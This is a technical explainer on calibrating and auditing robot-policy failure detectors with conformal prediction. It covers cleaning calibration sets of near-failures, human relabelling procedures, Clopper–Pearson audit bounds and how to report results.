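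The generated image helped only with writing the conditions. When Lyu and colleagues also showed it to a smaller model during the check, wrong rejections rose from 1.2% to 6.9%, probably because the image showed only one of several acceptable outcomes. PROVE's remaining errors mostly involved appliances that may not have started and doors or lids that had not quite closed.

Near-failures are much harder for these models to judge. Genua and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with human scores across all rollouts but only 0.05 among successes. Xue and colleagues tested three published automatic judges on 505 successes, and none had an average correlation above 0.22 with human ratings. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Jun Wang (2026) asked three models to identify current collisions and warn of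 imminent ones. The best F1 score, averaged over the possible answers, was 56%. Chen warns that a few frames can miss brief contact, a spill or a recovery, and that RoboJev is not a safety monitor.

Training a model to recognise specific events works better. Xue and colleagues trained one on 1,916 short clips labelled with problems such as collisions, poor grasps and unintended movement of a held object. In a check of 80 successful rollouts, it flagged 52 of the 62 with at least one such problem and 3 of the 18 without any. Its false-alarm rate is very uncertain because only 18 rollouts were clean, and not every labelled problem would violate an operator's safety requirements.

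The next table shows the effect of these error rates on a calibration set with 10% contamination and a 5% target. The values in the last column hold if the wrongly removed clean successes have the highest failure scores.

| Judge | Bad rollouts caught | Clean successes wrongly removed | Remaining contamination | Worst-case false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 86% | 13% | 1.8% | 18% |
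| GPT-6.1 Sol with PROVE | 94% | 1% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Judge in *OSCAR* | 90% | 34% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Xue and colleagues' event detector | 84% | 17% | 2.1% | 21% |

The first three rows may be too favourable because they come from tests that included obvious failures, whereas every false success in a calibration set has already passed a success check. Test sets also tend to leave out difficult cases, which would count as trimming if an engineer did it to a calibration set. Chen excluded 65 of 200 public videos from the accuracy figures because their outcomes were unclear, and Navasardyan and colleagues left out rollouts that one source had marked as suboptimal.

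### A relabelling procedure

The following procedure uses automatic judges to find suspicious rollouts but leaves the decision to people.

1. **Turn the written requirements into questions about events.** Reviewers might answer "Did the item slip by more than 2 cm?", "Did another object move?" and "Was the item in the box at the end?" Separate answers keep recoveries, harm and false successes apart. Each question also needs an "unclear" option.

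2. **Hide the failure scores.** A reviewer who knows that a rollout scored high may look harder for a fault and reject more high-scoring clean successes. If reviewers are to watch only the highest-scoring rollouts, the engineer can mix in some lower-scoring ones and shuffle the order, so that being on the list says nothing about the score. Reviewers shouldn't see an automatic judge's verdict either. In *RoboReward* (2026), each reviewer saw the proposed label and a model's reasons for it, which makes it easy to repeat the model's mistakes.

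3. **Give reviewers all the relevant evidence.** They should have the whole video and, where the robot recorded them, plots of force and joint data aligned with it. For questions about final placement, a close-up of the object helps. Short sessions reduce fatigue. Valle and colleagues spread their 908 rollouts over 15 days, with at most 160 in one session.

4. **Have two people rate the same random sample independently.** In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), one person scored every rollout of a given task. This keeps the standard consistent but provides no measure of that person's errors. A sample of 60 gives only a rough estimate: if the two reviewers agree on 54, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement runs from 80% to 95%. Raw agreement can also look high when near-failures are rare. Two reviewers who each reject 10% of rollouts at random will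 agree 82% of the time, so the engineer should also check how often they reject the same ones.

5. **Send disagreements to a third person.** The third reviewer should judge the recording before reading the first two verdicts. If many disagreements concern the same question, its wording is probably at fault, and the reviewers should apply a corrected version to the whole set. A third opinion cannot fix an error that the first two share, such as missing a hard contact that is invisible on video.

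6. **Confirm removals and keep unclear cases.** A person should check every rollout that an automatic judge wants to remove. If the evidence remains unclear, the rollout stays in the calibration set with a note. *RoboReward* discarded examples when the reviewer disagreed with the proposed label, which is reasonable for building a test set but could remove high-scoring clean successes from a calibration set.

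7. **Check some of the rollouts that the automatic judge accepted.** Reviewing only its rejections cannot reveal what it missed. The random sample from step 4 can serve here too, because it includes accepted rollouts. The share of near-failures and false successes among them gives an estimate of the remaining contamination.

8. **Record why each label changed.** The entry should contain the old and new labels, the requirement that the rollout broke, the time of the event, the evidence and the reviewers' names. "Near-failure: item slipped 4 cm at 12.3 seconds, visible on the wrist camera" is something another engineer can check. "Poor execution" is not.

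## Checking the recalibrated detector against clean test rollouts

Even if the reviewers removed every near-failure and false success and nothing else, the operator would not know the detector's false-alarm rate, because the 5% target limits only the rate averaged over possible calibration sets. Measuring this detector's rate requires new rollouts with carefully checked labels.

### One calibration set gives one false-alarm rate

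Suppose cleaning leaves 50 clean successes and the target false-alarm rate is 5%. The rank is ⌈0.95 × 51⌉ = 49, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 scores. Its false-alarm rate is the share of all clean successes that score higher. If the scores have no ties, calculating this share for each of the 50 scores gives numbers that behave like random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the score distribution. The threshold's false-alarm rate is therefore the second-smallest of 50 such numbers.

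For that number to lie near x, one of the 50 must fall near x, one below it and the other 48 above it. This gives the density

f(x) = 50 × 49 × x(1−x)⁴⁸,

which is a beta distribution with parameters a = 2 and b = 49. For other calibration sets, a = n+1−k and b = k. The standard formulas then give

mean = a/(a+b) = 2/51 = 3.9%,

standard deviation = √(ab / ((a+b)²(a+b+1))) = √(98 / (51² × 52)) = 2.7%.

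The mean is below 5% only because the rule rounds the rank up. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the tail of the distribution shows how often an unlucky calibration set occurs. In this example, the rate exceeds 5% when at most one of the 50 numbers falls below 0.05, which happens 28% of the time.

| Clean calibration rollouts | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Chance of a rate above 5% | Chance of a rate above 10% |
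|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 38% | 14% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 2.7% | 28% | 3.4% |
| 199 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 46% | 0.4% |

A larger set makes big overshoots rare, but it does not stop the rate from landing slightly above the target about half the time.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, used a toy problem in which failure depended on one observed and one hidden number. They used conformal prediction to build failure predictors from many separate datasets, with an error limit of 5%. The predictors met the limit on average, but many individual ones exceeded it. Their own method limits the error with high probability over the choice of dataset, but it needs a lot of data. They used 20,000 simulated environments to train a predictor for a drone.

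Conformal calibration can have a similar property if it uses a stricter rank. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the beta distribution to find the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of exceeding the target false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. With 199 clean successes and both the target and the limit set to 5%, the threshold moves from the 190th score to the 195th. The average false-alarm rate drops to 2.5%, and the chance of a rate above 5% is 2.7%. With 50 clean successes, even the highest score leaves a 7.7% chance, so no finite threshold meets the limit. The method needs at least 59. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) shows how to calculate such minimum sample sizes in general.

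The stricter rank still relies on the calibration set being clean. An audit on new rollouts does not.

### An audit with a frozen threshold

1. Freeze the score model, the threshold and the written requirements.
2. Record new rollouts of the same policy, with tasks and starting positions drawn as they will occur in deployment. The detector logs its alarms but does not stop the robot.
3. Have reviewers judge every rollout against the requirements without seeing scores or alarms.
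4. Count the clean successes, m, and the alarms among them, x.
5. Compute an upper bound U on the false-alarm rate by solving

Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(m, i) Uⁱ(1−U)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts out of m.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing x or fewer alarms if the true rate is U. Any higher rate would make that few alarms even less likely, so U is a 95% upper bound, known as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

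With no alarms, the equation reduces to (1−U)ᵐ = 0.05. For 59 clean successes, the upper bound U is 4.95%, which supports a false-alarm rate below 5% at 95% confidence. For 58, U is 5.03%. One alarm in 59 raises the bound to 7.8%, and two raise it to 10.3%.

| Alarms on clean successes | Clean successes needed for a bound below 5% | Clean successes needed for a bound below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
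| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 |

Small tests on physical robots leave very wide bounds on the false-alarm rate. In one of Farid and colleagues' drone tests, the drone could complete 13 of the 15 trials safely, and the predictor raised an alarm in one of those 13. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate is therefore 32%.

Failing an audit of the 5% bound is weak evidence against the detector. The number of alarms varies with both the calibration set and the test rollouts, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the beta-binomial distribution that accounts for both. A detector correctly calibrated on 50 clean successes has only a 21% chance of raising no alarms in 59 clean test rollouts, and about a 5% chance of raising seven or more. Calibrating for 5% and auditing for 10% is more realistic. The same detector would have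 a 61% chance of passing an audit that allows up to two alarms in 61 clean successes.

The engineer has to choose the limit and the number of rollouts in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that bounds for a fixed sample size do not allow optional stopping. Suppose the engineer plans for 59 clean successes, sees one alarm and extends the test to 93, hoping for no more. A detector with a true alarm rate of 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Recording until there are 59 clean successes is fine, because the decision to stop depends on the labels and not on the alarms.

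The rollouts also have to be independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to the failure rate of simulated policies, draws a new starting state and new disturbances for every episode. Independence is harder to achieve on a physical robot, where trials may share a setup, an operator or a worn part. If a loose gripper affects every rollout in an afternoon, 59 rollouts from that afternoon contain much less information than 59 spread over several weeks.

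If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the rollout would have been clean. In their mug-grasping tests, Farid and colleagues let the arm continue after an alarm. In their drone tests, an alarm did stop the drone, so they repeated those trials without the predictor. Repeating a trial works for a deterministic policy like theirs, but a policy that samples its actions may fail once and succeed the next time. The mug labels were also stricter than the task goal, since touching the mug with more than 20 N before the grasp counted as a failure even if the arm then lifted it.

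Reusing the calibration set for the audit would be uninformative, because the threshold is set using those same scores. In a set of 50, exactly one score lies above it, so the measured rate would be 2% for every detector. Similarly, if the engineer changes the threshold because of a failed audit, the next audit needs new rollouts.

### Certificates that need clean data

Wang proves the audit bound for any conformal method, however the engineer chose the calibration data. The bound therefore holds even if the engineer trimmed that data with a cut-off picked after trying several, as long as the audit rollouts weren't used to pick it. If none of 59 audit rollouts raises an alarm, the bound certifies a coverage of at least 95.05%.

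Another of Wang's certificates bounds the whole score distribution at once, so it applies to any threshold. With 59 clean successes, though, it adds a margin of about 16 percentage points to the measured false-alarm rate, and reducing that margin to one point takes about 15,000 clean successes.

Another way to bound the error rate is to combine separate limits on the contamination rate and on the effects of trimming. In Wang's main simulation, the loosest trimming cut-off had an actual error rate of 10.5%, but this method could guarantee only a rate below about 27%. The limits also have to come from independent data.

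Labelled successes that nobody has reviewed cannot replace the clean sample. Suppose 100 of them include ten near-failures, and the detector raises ten alarms. The false-alarm rate on clean successes is zero if all ten alarms fall on near-failures, but 10/90, or about 11%, if they all fall on clean successes. We can't tell these cases apart from the alarm count, even with more unreviewed rollouts.

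An upper limit on the contamination rate ε limits the alarm rate on clean successes, as it does in calibration. With ε at its upper limit, the clean alarm rate is at most the alarm rate on all labelled successes divided by 1−ε, before allowing for sampling error. But finding the limit on ε still requires judging a sample of rollouts.

Reviewing only the labelled successes that triggered an alarm saves time and gives an exact count of false alarms, but it leaves the number of clean successes unknown. Nine false alarms among 200 labelled successes suggest a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, but if only 180 of those successes are clean, the rate is 5%. Dividing by 1−ε, where ε is the fraction of labelled successes that are near-failures, corrects for this too. As in relabelling, the reviewers should also receive some rollouts without alarms. This shortcut does not measure how many near-failures the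 detector misses.

### How coarse test labels mislead

Robotics papers usually count every alarm on a labelled success as a false alarm. Agia, for example, labels each test rollout from its final state alone. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of successful episodes with an alarm.

Suppose 10% of the labelled successes in a test set are near-failures, and the detector flags 5% of clean successes and 60% of near-failures. The apparent false-alarm rate is

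0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 60% = 10.5%,

more than twice the true rate. If a better detector flags 90% of near-failures and still only 5% of clean successes, its apparent rate is 13.5%. One that flags just 10% of near-failures gets 5.5% and looks best of the three.

Small differences between published detectors are therefore hard to interpret. In one comparison, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports false alarm rates of 5% for one version of its detector and 7% for another. Two detectors with identical false alarm rates on clean successes would also differ by 2 percentage points if 10% of the successes were near-failures and one detector flagged 20 percentage points more of them.

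The apparent rate can also lead an engineer to undo the cleaning. If the engineer sees 10.5% and raises the threshold until the test shows 5%, they have calibrated on the contaminated mixture again and lose the detections that cleaning had restored.

### A table for reporting the results

The table below avoids this confusion by giving each kind of rollout its own row. It shows an invented test of 200 rollouts. The engineer applies two thresholds to the same recorded scores, one calibrated on all labelled successes and the other calibrated after cleaning. Brackets show two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

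| Kind of rollout | Alarms before cleaning | Alarms after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean successes | 2 of 150 (0.2–4.7%) | 6 of 150 (1.5–8.5%) |
| Near-failures | 6 of 16 (15–65%) | 10 of 16 (35–85%) |
| False successes | 1 of 4 (1–81%) | 3 of 4 (19–99%) |
| Recorded failures | 23 of 30 (58–90%) | 27 of 30 (73–98%) |
| Everything labelled successful | 9 of 170 (2–10%) | 19 of 170 (7–17%) |

The last row sums the first three, and on its own it would suggest that cleaning had doubled the false alarms. Zwart recommends tables like this, with one count for each combination of decision and true label, because other rates can be calculated from them later. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) explains that the counts matter as well as the percentages because a percentage supports a much weaker conclusion when it comes from fewer trials.

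The old threshold does better on a false-alarm audit. Its one-sided bound is about 4%, compared with 7.7% for the new one. But it misses seven of the 30 failures, while the new one misses three.

Both thresholds were applied to the same rollouts, so the overlap between their intervals for recorded failures does not show that the improvement is noise. The new threshold is lower, so it raises every alarm the old one did and can only add more. It caught four additional failures out of 30, and the 95% interval for that gain is 4% to 31%.

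A detector with a separate threshold for each task also needs a separate table for each. Huang, Cai and colleagues tested their surgical detector on 20 held-out successes for each of four tasks. With the wrist camera, it raised two false alarms in 80 rollouts, both on the task of placing a ring over a post. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 7.7% for the pooled rollouts, but 28% for the ring task and 14% for each of the other three. They also trained the score model four times with different random seeds. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so a retrained score model also needs a new audit.

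### Signs that cleaning went too far or not far enough

These signs suggest that the engineer removed too many clean successes:

- The detector raises far more alarms on clean test successes than the target allows, such as seven or more in 59.
- Several clean test successes score higher than every rollout left in the calibration set. With 179 rollouts left and 59 clean test successes, three or more would do so only 1.5% of the time if the calibration set were still representative.
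- The removed share is well above the contamination rate found in a random sample.
- The records do not name the requirement that each removed rollout broke.

Other signs suggest that near-failures or false successes remain:

- The rollout whose score sets the threshold turns out to be a near-failure when someone watches it again. This check takes a minute and is worth doing for every calibration.
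- A random sample of the rollouts left in the set still contains near-failures.
- Clean test successes trigger almost no alarms. After calibration on 199 clean successes, the chance of no alarms in 150 clean test rollouts is 0.3%. After calibration on 50 it is 6%, so the same result means much less.

A low detection rate on near-failures does not belong on either list, because the score may not respond to them. If near-failures and clean successes have almost completely overlapping scores in the test set, the detector needs a different score.
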